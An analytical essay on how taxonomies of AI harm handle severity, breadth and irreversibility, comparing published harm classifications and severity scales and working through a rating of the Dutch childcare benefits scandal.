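# Severity, breadth and irreversibility in taxonomies of AI harm

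## What harm-type taxonomies record and what they leave out

A taxonomy of AI harm sorts the damage that AI systems do, or could do, into named groups. Product teams use these taxonomies to look for problems before a release, auditors and regulators use them to decide what to check, and people who keep public records of AI failures use them to label entries. Researchers, companies and government bodies have published dozens, most of them since 2020. The usual design is the harm-type taxonomy, which sorts harms by kind, such as discrimination, loss of privacy or physical injury, without rating their size.

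The size of a harm has at least three parts. Severity is how bad the harm is for each person or thing affected. Breadth is how many people the harm affects and how widely they are spread; human-rights texts call it scope. Irreversibility is the degree to which nobody can restore things to how they were before the harm. Each is a magnitude axis, a dimension for rating harms, and a harm can rate high on one but low on another. A hospital algorithm that wrongly keeps one patient off a transplant list may do severe and irreversible harm to a single person. A voice assistant that mishears a regional accent slightly annoys many people, but only until an engineer fixes it.

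### Harm, risk and incident

Definitions of harm differ mainly in who or what can suffer it. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) defines harm as the adverse lived experiences that result from a system operating in the world, a definition centred on people. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) defines it as "physical, psychological or other form of damage to third-parties", and counts businesses and the natural environment among the victims. A definition that covers both is an outcome that leaves people, or things people value, worse off.

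A risk is a harm that may happen, but definitions differ on whether they include the size of that harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) uses the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of risk as the magnitude and likelihood of harm. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) follows the Society for Risk Analysis and defines risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. A full description of a risk must therefore include the size of the harm under the first definition, while under the second a risk can be listed simply because the harm is possible.

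An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections, holds more than 3,000 incidents. Li and colleagues point out that such collections treat each incident as a single event, so they rarely include harms that build up over months or years, such as a slow loss of human creative skill. This gap matters particularly for breadth.

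### Five categories from 172 sources

Shelby and colleagues, a team mostly from Google, wanted a shared vocabulary for harms that computing researchers had been describing under many different names. They carried out a scoping review, a literature survey meant to map a field. They found 85 articles in an index of computing literature and 125 more by following citations and searching other organisations' publications. After excluding 38 that were off topic or had no full text, they had 172. Two researchers went through every source and noted its year, venue and description of harm. The team then grouped similar descriptions, merging "physical injury" into "physical harm", for instance, and arrived at five categories after three rounds.

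| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Beliefs about social groups that reproduce unjust hierarchies | Online adverts containing the word "arrest" appeared more often in searches for Black-identifying first names than for white-identifying ones |
| Allocative | Withholding information, opportunities or resources from historically marginalised groups | Systems wrongly deny people of colour welfare benefits, kidney transplants and mortgages |
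| Quality-of-service | Worse performance for some groups of users | Speech recognition had a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | Damage to relations between people, or to a person's sense of agency | After a break-up, a driver found that a second person was connecting to her car through its app |
| Societal | Damage to social systems such as politics, culture or the economy | Automated accounts spread propaganda, silence opponents and sway votes |

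Each category divides into sub-types, and each sub-type has a description and a quoted example. There is no column for severity, breadth or irreversibility. The gap goes back to the reading stage: the researchers' spreadsheet had a place for how a source framed a harm and none for how large the harm was. (Why authors design their schemes this way is a separate matter.)

A single category can contain harms of very different severity. The allocative example has one row for being refused a mortgage or a kidney. The interpersonal category can include fatal collisions and stalking, but also a photo app that distracted someone at work by showing them a picture of their dead mother. Shelby and colleagues put all of these in the right categories if the aim is to sort harms by kind.

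The team found 68 distinct codes for societal harm, 66 for interpersonal harm, 14 for representational harm, 11 for allocative harm and 10 for quality-of-service harm. These figures count the different ways researchers had described each type of harm, not the size of the harms. A category with many codes could still contain mostly small harms.

### Two later schemes with the same design

Abercrombie and colleagues based their taxonomy on real events, whereas Shelby and colleagues had used literature. More than 25 volunteers drew on the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of over 1,500 AI incidents and controversies. They tested drafts of the taxonomy between February and April 2024 by making over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents, with a statistical check on how far the annotators agreed. The resulting taxonomy has nine harm types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial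 and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. The types contain 69 narrower "specific harms".

Annotators also mark each harm as "actual" or "potential", based on the evidence for it rather than how severe it is. A harm is actual when public sources state that it happened, and potential when they suggest that it is reasonably likely. A confirmed one-hour outage at a corner shop would be actual, while a probable but unconfirmed death would be potential.

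Some of the definitions do indicate the size of a harm. "Trauma" means a severe and lasting shock, so the label records both severity and duration. The scheme also separates the deterioration of one person's health from damage to public health. But the definitions don't indicate size consistently. The specific harm "loss of life" is defined to cover both suicide and extinction, so a single death and the death of everyone would carry the same label. Abercrombie and colleagues themselves warn that an oversimplified taxonomy can mislead people about the severity of harms and lead to inadequate responses.

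The AI Risk Repository, built by a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a catalogue of other people's catalogues. In its 2025 version Slattery and colleagues had extracted 1,612 risks from 65 documents; the version published in March 2026, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, has 1,725 from 74. The team sorts every entry in two ways. The causal taxonomy asks whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether on purpose, and whether before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy assigns it to one of seven risk domains, which are broad classes of possible harm:

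- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These divide further into 24 subdomains.

None of these fields records how large a harm is. Slattery and colleagues say the database "does not convey the impact or likelihood of risks", and they present it as a catalogue without arguing that some risks matter more than others. The percentages they publish measure how often authors list each risk, but like the code counts above, they are easy to misread, in this case as a ranking of the risks. In the 2025 version, exposure to toxic content accounts for 8% of the entries, while cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm together account for 5%.

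The three schemes here leave out the size of a harm, but some other taxonomies include it. Li and colleagues note that some consider how severe a harm is, whom it reaches and whether it is reversible. Abercrombie and colleagues credit a 2023 paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, with a severity dimension.

### Why "societal" is not a measure of breadth

The word "societal" identifies what is harmed. It doesn't record breadth, one of the missing axes, although it seems to suggest a harm that reaches everybody. In Shelby and colleagues' scheme, what is harmed is a social system: public knowledge, a culture, a government, an economy or an ecosystem.

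The paper does mention extent. It refers to "macro-level effects" and to the "widespread, repetitive or accumulative character" of algorithmic systems, and it says that people often feel these harms indirectly and later on. But the category doesn't require a minimum number of people, and several harms in it affect one person at a time, such as wrongful arrest, an unreasonable search and an error in a court transcript. Speech recognition that fails Black speakers across a whole country is still classed under quality-of-service, however many speakers it affects.

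In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) separates individual, collective and societal harm using the example of a biased facial recognition system. When the system discriminates against a person of colour, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of these harms across everyone the system treats this way. Societal harm is damage to the interest that all members of a society, including those the system never scans, have in living where the state and others treat citizens equally. Breadth, as a count of people, belongs to collective harm, because societal harm on Smuha's account goes beyond any sum of harms to individuals.

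It is more sensible to treat the label "societal" as a hint about breadth and still count the people affected. Giving every societal harm the breadth of the whole society, because everyone holds the damaged interest, is coherent, but it makes the rating useless for comparison. A manipulated vote for a town council would score the same as a manipulated national election in the same country. Abercrombie and colleagues make the weaker link between societal harm and breadth when they observe that damage to public health is likely once many individuals' health gets worse.

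### One label for a refused loan and a national scandal

Suppose a bank's scoring software wrongly refuses a loan to a woman from a minority that lenders have long turned away. She complains, a clerk finds the error, and the bank pays out the loan within the week.

In the second case, which is real, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud between 2004 and 2019. It stopped their benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over tiny mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). An algorithm meant to find cheats led to the false accusations, as NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) describes.

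Both cases can be classified as allocative harm. Shelby and colleagues list welfare benefits and mortgages together in their example of the sub-type "opportunity loss". Informal ratings of severity, breadth and irreversibility distinguish the two cases.

**Severity.** The loan applicant's week of worry and delay is a slight harm, though it would be worse if she had lost a house in the meantime. In the Netherlands, people lost their homes, marriages broke up, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from their families, Dutch News reports. The harm was also uneven. Compensation depends partly on how much money a parent lost and how long the trouble lasted, with a minimum of €30,000. By the end of 2025, 26,532 parents had awards of no more than €30,000, and 1,864 had awards above €90,000, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*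 (2026), a progress report on the compensation scheme. Awards are a crude measure of suffering, but their wide range suggests that a single severity rating for the whole scandal would hide large differences in how badly parents were harmed.

**Breadth.** The loan case has one victim, while the number in the Dutch case is disputed. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress and the Dutch Ministry of Finance had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. The newspaper NRC has since reported, citing seven people closely involved and internal documents, that at least 20,000 of the parents who received compensation were not really victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). If so, the true figure is below about 24,000. But the official count may also be too low, because roughly 2,200 objections about whether a parent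 was a victim were still open, and it leaves out children and former partners, for whom the ministry runs separate schemes. The Dutch case has far more victims than the loan case on any of these counts, but the total depends on whom one decides to include.

**Irreversibility.** The bank can put its applicant almost exactly where she would have been. The Dutch state can do something similar with money, and has tried to. Awards average about €40,400, and the government took over or cancelled €887 million of parents' debts and arrears. In September 2023 ministers were still writing to affected parents to offer a support team and free legal aid (Government of the Netherlands, *Targeted support offered to victims of the childcare benefits scandal*, 2023). Such help may improve a family's present situation, but it cannot give back the years that a child spent in care. A single case can thus contain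 one harm that is largely reversible and another that is not.

Adding a severity score to each category would not fix a harm-type taxonomy, because a category such as "allocative" has no severity of its own. The score has to apply to an incident, or to a risk described in enough detail to identify who would suffer and for how long.

Finer categories do not remove the problem. Abercrombie and colleagues would give these two cases different labels, since they file lost opportunities under financial and business harm and lost benefits under human rights and civil liberties, but the labels still differ only by kind of harm. If the tax office had stopped one family's benefit by mistake and restored it a week later, that case would get the same label as the scandal, "benefits/entitlements loss".

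## Why taxonomy authors leave magnitude out

Taxonomy authors often leave out the size of harms deliberately. Shelby and colleagues have published their reasons. Other reasons come from the limitations taxonomy authors admit, and from sociological and anthropological research on the effects of classifying and measuring things.

### Noticing a harm before weighing it

A team cannot rate a harm it has never thought of. Shelby and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for a practitioner who knows very little about harms, perhaps an engineer whose product has no users yet, and wanted to widen the range of harms that person looks for. Scores could work against this, because a busy reader would start with the highest-scoring harms and stop when time ran out.

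Shelby and colleagues call their taxonomy "not prescriptive in its ordering of harms", and they offer no guidance on which harms ought to count as worse. They also say it would be a mistake to use the taxonomy alone to quantify how much harm a system does. They expect organisations to already have assessment procedures that the taxonomy can supplement.

The warning about quantifying also has a technical basis, because the categories overlap. If speech recognition garbles an applicant's video interview, she suffers a quality-of-service harm, and if she then loses the job, she also suffers an allocative harm. Adding up a score for each category would count part of the event twice. Abercrombie and colleagues let annotators attach as many harms to an incident as they can find, so a total under their scheme would depend partly on how thorough the annotator was.

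But it is hard to keep noticing harms separate from weighing them, as Shelby and colleagues recognise. They accept that a taxonomy can draw attention to some issues over others, and that practitioners who rely on one may stop imagining harms outside it. They cite *Sorting Things Out*, in which Bowker and Star (1999) argue that every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". Bowker and Star think this is inescapable, and they call it an ethical choice that is dangerous but not bad. In one of their examples, an official who zones an area as residential or industrial has not put a price on it, but the label affects later economic decisions about it.

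Shelby and colleagues divide representational harm into six sub-types and allocative harm into two. They took the six from an earlier taxonomy of image-tagging systems to keep the terms consistent. A team that gives each sub-type equal time will spend three times as long on representational harm as on allocative harm, even though nobody decided that it matters three times as much.

This doesn't oblige taxonomy authors to add scores, but it does mean that someone has to weigh the harms later and will need facts to do so. Abercrombie and colleagues say that risk management needs both the likelihood of an incident and the harm to expect from it. An annotator who has the news reports open can note how many people an incident affected, and for how long, with little extra effort. A risk manager who receives only the label has to find those reports and read them.

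### What a rating can attach to

"Physical harm" covers both a bruise and a massacre, just as "allocative harm" covered both the refused loan and the Dutch benefits scandal. The same technical failure can also be negligible in one industry and catastrophic in another, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts. On this view, a taxonomy has no column for magnitude because magnitude depends on the particular case rather than the category of harm.

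A single rating for physical harm can depend almost entirely on how the rater summarizes the incidents. If 999 incidents each bruised one person and one incident killed 1,000 people, a rating could be based on the typical incident, which is a bruise, or on the worst, which is 1,000 deaths. It could also be based on the average of one death per incident, although no incident killed exactly one person.

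That is a good argument against rating categories, but incidents can also be rated, and so can forecasts of what a risk domain will lead to.

| Object of the rating | What the rater has to decide or know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A category, such as physical harm | Which case should stand for all the others | Typical, average and worst cases can be very far apart |
| An incident | What happened, to whom and for how long | Only recorded events get a rating |
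| A forecast for a risk domain | Which outcomes are likely in a stated period and under stated conditions | The rating is an opinion, and one domain can mix very different threats |

Ratings of past incidents have the firmest evidence behind them, but the records are incomplete. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that developers and operators have little incentive to publicise their failures, because publicity could expose them to lawsuits and damage their reputations. The records also can't cover kinds of disaster that have never happened.

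Forecasts can cover such disasters. Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds of a Delphi study, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. The study covered 24 risk domains, which were the subdomains of the AI Risk Repository, and experts rated severity only for domains they knew about. They estimated how bad the harm from each domain would be over the next five years, rather than how bad fraud, for instance, is in general. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which organisations and governments take no new precautions specific to AI, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they take cost-effective ones.

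In every domain, mean overall severity was between 0.36 and 0.53 points lower in the scenario with mitigations, on a scale from 1 to 5. A single fixed score for each domain could not have represented both scenarios.

Forecasting for a whole domain brings back part of the problem with categories. The domain "weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone attacker misusing an off-the-shelf tool, so two experts could give the same rating with different threats in mind. Saeri and colleagues accepted this because finer divisions would have made an already long survey too burdensome. They suggest that later work examine the variation within the highest-priority domains, which seems the right focus.

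In principle, the same scale can cover both incidents and forecasts. Saeri and colleagues adapted their scale partly from a framework for analysing AI incidents by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

### The judgements inside a common scale

Commensuration is the sociological term for comparing different things by a common metric, as an insurer does when it puts a sum of money on a lost hand. Critics object that the comparison rests on moral and political judgements that readers can't see in the resulting number. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose work Goodale (2023) discusses in *Justice in the Vernacular*, argued that human-rights indicators depend on an elaborate and largely obscured process of commensuration. Glynos and Voutyras (2021) report a similar worry that valuation techniques more widely present contestable value judgements as neutral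 expertise, though they add that other scholars see virtues in these techniques.

The scale in the expert survey shows how such a judgement can be made unintentionally. A "catastrophic" outcome means, among other things, more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. Taken literally, the two thresholds equate one death with $100,000. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, which implied $10,000 per death. They raised it after a trial run because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. That was a sensible reason unrelated to the value of a life, but the change made the implied value of a life ten times higher.

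Saeri and colleagues say that their anchors, the descriptions that tell raters what each level means, may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and they did not mean to set an exchange rate between them. For example, they place a lasting authoritarian takeover at the same level as one million deaths, but allow that it might belong nearer to 100 million.

Some harms have no place on the scale. One of the survey's 24 domains was AI welfare, which concerns harm to AI systems themselves, but none of its ten areas of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss, democratic norms and privacy, covered harm to AI systems. Experts were instructed to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. They found this difficult, and the domain received low ratings. Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts and warn readers not to conclude that the experts thought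 it unimportant.

Groups with little influence face a similar danger. Shelby and colleagues prioritised, where they could, harms as marginalised communities describe them. One example is the alienation of a speaker who has to change how she talks before a voice assistant understands her. A rater thinking of deaths and dollars would probably call that negligible, and may never have experienced it. Of the experts in the survey, 79% were from Europe or North America and 68% were men. Abercrombie and colleagues are also concerned about what they call normalisation, where a harm that is devastating for one group can come to seem minor when people classify it by comparison with other events.

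These objections to a common scale are serious, but people also set priorities without one. Saeri and colleagues cite guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that organisations must triage risks because their resources are finite. Abercrombie and colleagues recommend their own taxonomy, which has no ranking, as an aid to prioritising mitigation, and they expect policymakers to use incident databases when setting priorities for enforcement. Whoever then ranks the harms might go by press coverage, or by which customer complained, and need not write down a reason. There is little reason to expect marginalised groups to do better under that arrangement. With a published scale, they at least have something to dispute. Both thresholds are in print, so anyone can work out the figure of $100,000 per death and object to it.

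Rating severity, breadth and irreversibility separately also gives small groups some protection, because in a single total, a low rating for breadth could hide a high rating for severity.

Publishing a scale is a limited safeguard, since readers tend to remember a number and forget the caveats. The survey's headline finding is that experts gave 18 of the 24 domains at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual. According to a footnote, 10% is only a reference level, and small changes to the anchors could move a domain across it. Publishing a scale also doesn't give the people it affects any part in writing it. Shelby and colleagues want communities to have more say in describing harms, and the same argument applies to writing the anchors.

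### Harms too new to measure

Practitioners may have to anticipate harms before a product has users or even a prototype. Shelby and colleagues add that there may be little research on actual harms to consult when a type of algorithm is new, as code generation and text-to-image models were when they wrote. Abercrombie and colleagues note that direct effects are hard to tell from indirect ones, and that harms change as people find new ways to misuse a technology. Under these conditions, a rating can be a guess that looks like a measurement. A low guess is especially risky because a team may take it as a reason to stop investigating.

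However, a rater can spread probability over several severity levels instead of choosing one. Saeri and colleagues gave each expert 100 points to divide among five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who is certain that the harm will be substantial can put all 100 points there, while one who has no idea might put 20 on each level. If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, both experts have a mean of 3, but the full distributions show that the first ruled out catastrophe and the second gave it a one-in-five chance.

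Experts' average ratings in the survey clustered around "substantial", but they differed most over the extremes and disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement in domains with no historical record, such as the concentration of power and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend). Knowing how much experts disagree about a novel harm is useful in itself.

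Experts can use a distribution to show doubt about how bad a harm will be, but not about whether the scale suits the harm. This was a problem for AI welfare, where several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about how the question was framed. A "don't know" option, which the survey offered for some other questions, would partly solve this, and space for written reasons can help more.

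The choice of experts also matters more when there is little evidence. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting research in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They add that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Ratings of novel harms are therefore best treated as informed opinion, open to revision as evidence comes in, but they are still more useful than no rating to someone who has to decide before the evidence exists.

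The four arguments do rule out a fixed rating for a category. Such a rating might also go out of date when the next kind of system appears. People can also argue over the rating of a single case, such as the Dutch scandal, but they would be arguing about what happened to particular families and how sure the rater was.

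## Severity: rating how bad a harm is

Rating a case like the Dutch scandal requires a set of levels and a description of what belongs at each one. These levels form an ordinal scale, which means they have an order but no known distances between them, so the step from level 2 to level 3 may be much smaller than the step from 4 to 5. One scale for AI harm grew out of work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and two other teams have since developed it.

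### From ten categories to five levels

In the first edition of CSET's taxonomy, from 2021, annotators rated the overall severity of 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The definitions on the database's *CSETv0* page range from "negligible", a minor inconvenience or expense that is easy to put right, to "critical", many deaths or serious disruption at a national or global scale. Annotators rated 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and marked another 16 as unclear. The definitions also cover harm that nearly happened, so a car that just missed a pedestrian could get the same label as a car that killed one.

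*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out the CSET AI Harm Framework, which does not rate severity. The framework divides harm into tangible harm, which other people can observe and verify, and intangible harm, which they usually can't. The tangible categories are physical harm, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The intangible ones are harmful content, differential treatment, and harm to rights, democratic norms or privacy. Hoffmann and Frase left severity and "spread", their word for breadth, to future versions, and noted that research on how to measure them was still under way, particularly for intangible harm.

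CSET doesn't appear to have added severity or spread to its framework since, and the summary on its website still describes both as future additions. From June 2022 until they stopped in June 2024, CSET annotators applied the second edition of the taxonomy, which follows the framework, to nearly 300 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show fields such as the industry, the basis of any discrimination and how independently the system was working, but none for severity. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) went back to the incidents to study how harm comes about and identified six mechanisms, such as misuse and failures of human oversight.

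The five levels come from Mylius (2025), not CSET. His paper, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, kept the ten categories and rated each one from negligible to catastrophic, with numerical criteria where possible. Because the number of incident reports could grow beyond what people can read, he had a language model assign the ratings. The model first summarises the reports on an incident and lists the harms in them, then rates each harm in a separate step from that list alone. Mylius withheld the reporters' commentary at this stage because he had found it contributed to wrong ratings. The model also writes a short reason for every decision so that a person can trace mistakes.

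The tool now runs MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 incidents according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*. The current scale, in MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, has 13 categories. The three additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. In every category, "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so counting negligible ratings does not give the number of slight harms.

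For their 2025 survey, Saeri and colleagues adapted the version with ten categories. Six experts first tested it while thinking aloud, and the team adjusted the thresholds in response. The table shows four of the ten categories. Level 1, negligible, covers anything from no harm to minor injuries, a loss of less than $10,000, a contained leak of basic data or slight irregularities in an election.

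| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach of identifiable data, up to 1,000 people | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach of identifiable data, up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression, weakened democratic institutions |
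| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy | Breakdown of democratic institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

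The highest severity rating is now reserved for much worse harms than it was in 2021. Hoffmann and Frase cite the two crashes of Boeing 737 Max aircraft, which killed 346 people and involved an automated flight-control system. Under CSET's first edition, the crashes would be rated critical, the highest label, because they caused "many" deaths. On the survey's scale they rate a 4, as does any disaster that kills between 100 and a million people.

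### Rating the Dutch benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal is also in the AI Incident Database, as a single incident. A rater applying the survey's scale to it would go through the columns one at a time.

Financial loss is the easiest harm to rate. The average compensation award, about €40,400, is a rough stand-in for what one family lost, and it would put one family at level 2. To rate the whole scandal, the rater has to multiply that award by the number of victims, which is disputed. The lowest estimate, about 24,000 parents, gives just under €1 billion, and the official count of 43,753 gives about €1.8 billion. Both totals fall at level 4. An advantage of such wide levels is that the dispute over the number of victims doesn't change the rating here.

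For differential treatment, level 2 is "clear to systemic discrimination" and level 3 is "widespread to institutionalized discrimination". Hoffmann and Frase describe how the tax office's model treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, so immigrant families were disproportionately accused. A government office that builds nationality into its model has institutionalised the discrimination, which suggests a 3. But it was also systemic, so a second rater could defend a 2 from the same facts.

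For human and civil rights, levels 2 and 3 both refer to thousands of people, but level 2 covers severe "restrictions" and level 3 covers major "violations". The rater has to decide which of these describes false accusations of fraud and the removal of more than 1,600 children from their families. Level 3 seems right. The survey's version has no column for the children's distress, though that distress would fit under the tracker's new category of psychological harm.

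Physical harm gets a 1 unless the rater finds evidence that the scandal injured or killed someone. Privacy also gets a 1 if the rater takes that column to be about leaks and surveillance, because the tax office misused data it already held.

The result is a 4, two 3s and several 1s. The tracker keeps these ratings separate, but the survey's experts forecast harm from a whole risk domain and gave one set of probabilities for all ten columns. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on a single column, perhaps money, because it is easy to quantify.

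Another weakness of the financial column in a case like this is that it measures losses in dollars, regardless of who bears them. A $9,000 loss that could make a family on benefits lose its home is rated negligible, and a $2 million loss is rated substantial even for a bank that would hardly notice it. CSET's 2021 definition of negligible was based on whether the harm was easy to put right, which is vaguer but closer to how bad the loss is for the person who suffers it.

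### Are a million deaths and authoritarian lock-in equally bad?

Mylius says he doesn't claim that the same level means the same amount of harm in different categories. He intends the levels only to rank harms within a category, so a 4 for privacy is worse than a 3 for privacy. This works for the tracker because each category has its own rating. But the survey needed one rating for each domain, so an expert who expected a million deaths and an expert who expected authoritarian lock-in would both put their points on level 5.

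There are good reasons to think lock-in is worse. "Authoritarian takeover" already appears at level 4, so lock-in seems to add permanence. A regime that nobody can remove could oppress billions over many generations, and might well kill more than a million of them. This is presumably why Saeri and colleagues allow that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

On the other hand, a death is a complete and certain loss to the person who dies, while life under an authoritarian government ranges from tolerable to horrific. Permanence is also hard to establish, since many regimes that people believed would last forever later fell. The survey asked about the five years to 2030, when nobody will be able to confirm that a new regime is permanent.

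I don't expect experts to settle this with the current wording, because it leaves out the most important facts, such as how many people live under the regime and for how long. It's also unclear whether "global" applies to the lock-in as well as to the democratic collapse, so the description could cover permanent dictatorship in one small country or everywhere.

Level 5 also has no upper limit. An outcome as bad as one million deaths, one as bad as 100 million deaths, and human extinction all get the same rating. The disagreement about lock-in therefore doesn't affect whether lock-in belongs at level 5. It matters when someone treats all level 5 outcomes as alike, for example by comparing two domains only on their chance of catastrophe.

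The dollar amount treated as equivalent to one death isn't constant across the levels. Level 3 starts at one casualty or $1 million, and level 4 at roughly 100 deaths or $100 million, so both imply $1 million per death. At level 5 the figure drops to $100,000, as calculated earlier. To keep it at $1 million, financial catastrophe would have to start at $1 trillion.

The team raised the bottom of level 5 from $10 billion to $100 billion but left the top of level 4 at $10 billion, which created a gap between the two levels. Property damage has the same gap. Saeri and colleagues point out that a loss of $50 billion does not fit any level.

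The gap is a problem because the existing damage that prompted the change may fall within it. An expert who is certain of a $50 billion loss might split 100 points between levels 4 and 5, and a reader would then mistake a confident forecast for an uncertain one. Extending level 4 up to $100 billion would fix this without changing what counts as catastrophic.

The word "casualties" causes a similar problem because it often includes the injured. If a faulty medical device seriously injured 5,000 people and killed nobody, a rater could choose level 2, which specifies no deaths, or level 4, which specifies mass casualties.

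### Severity, breadth and irreversibility in one score

The survey's scale measures more than severity in the strict sense, which is how much each affected person or thing is harmed, and it measures different things in different columns.

The privacy column rates harm mostly by the number of people affected, so a leak that is far worse for its victims can get a lower score. If a clinic's chatbot leaks the HIV status of 900 named patients, and some of them lose their jobs or partners as a result, the leak scores a 2. If a shopping app leaks the names and email addresses of two million customers, who then get more junk mail, the leak scores a 4.

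The levels in the environmental column depend heavily on whether nature can recover. Level 1 is minor, reversible damage, level 2 ranges from mostly to partly reversible damage, and level 4 includes irreversible damage to habitats, such as the extinction of a species. Level 5 emphasizes area instead, with devastation across a continent or the globe.

The physical harm scale measures severity at its lower levels, where moving from level 2 to level 3 means moving from injury to death. Above level 3, the levels differ in the number of deaths, so the harm to each person killed in a level 5 disaster is as severe as the harm to the single victim of a level 3 accident.

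A score of 4 could therefore mean that a few hundred people died, that millions of people had their data leaked, or that a species went extinct. Someone choosing a response needs to know which, because an irreversible harm calls for prevention, while money can often repair a small loss to many people. Adding a separate breadth rating to this scale would also count breadth twice in the privacy column and hardly at all in the environmental one.

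The alternative is to describe each severity level by what happens to one person. For privacy, severity would depend on what the data reveals and what others can do with it, and the number of people affected would be rated separately as breadth. In the Dutch case, the severity rating would then be a range, from a family that repaid a modest sum to a family that lost its children.

Separate ratings take more work. The survey covered 24 domains in two scenarios, so an expert who knew every domain would give 48 sets of probabilities. Rating three axes separately would have raised that to 144, on top of the questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible. A combined score is a reasonable compromise for a survey of that length, provided readers take it as overall severity. The extra work is small for a single incident, where the rater has already read the reports.

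### Harms that build up across many incidents

A scale for single incidents can miss a harm that is large only in total. If a million people each lose $500 to separate voice-cloning scams, each loss is negligible, but the total is $500 million. That would rate a 4 if one event had caused it.

The rating depends on how an editor divides events into incidents. Hoffmann notes that some entries in the AI Incident Database record one instance of harm, while others combine related events that journalists have joined into one story. The Dutch scandal has one entry and rates a 4 for financial loss. If an editor had filed each family separately, there would be tens of thousands of entries, most of them probably rated 1 or 2.

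Some harms never appear as incidents because they don't happen on a particular day that a journalist could report. MIT gives job losses as an example of a diffuse harm that its scale cannot capture. Hoffmann's examples are AI's energy use, the effect on education when students rely on AI too much, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. The gap is visible in the environmental column, where an earlier version of the tracker had only one incident rated above negligible, according to MIT's *Harm Severity*. That is weak evidence that AI does little environmental damage, because the damage comes mainly from the electricity, water and materials used by the whole industry.

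A forecast for a whole risk domain covers everything that happens over several years, so the survey's experts could count diffuse harms such as job losses. But Saeri and colleagues suspect that the thresholds are easier to picture for some domains, such as attacks on security, than for gradual social and economic change, and that this may have influenced the ratings. For example, an attack that kills a million people is easier to imagine than the point at which a slow decline in the quality of work becomes "severe".

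Raters can also add up an accumulated harm from statistics, such as a year of losses to voice-cloning scams, and rate the total. That would need good figures on how much of the loss AI caused, which are rarely available.

### How far raters agree

Even a well-designed scale is of limited use if two people apply it to the same incident and get different results. The most direct evidence on whether raters agree comes from a small trial in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the reports on ten incidents, without using outside information, and rated all ten types of harm for every incident, giving 100 pairs of ratings.

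MIT measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

This kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of two levels counts four times as much as a difference of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two reviewers scored 0.31 on severity, which means their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. By convention, this is only "fair" agreement. The same reviewers reached 0.56, or "moderate" agreement, when they sorted the incidents into the risk levels of the European Union's AI Act.

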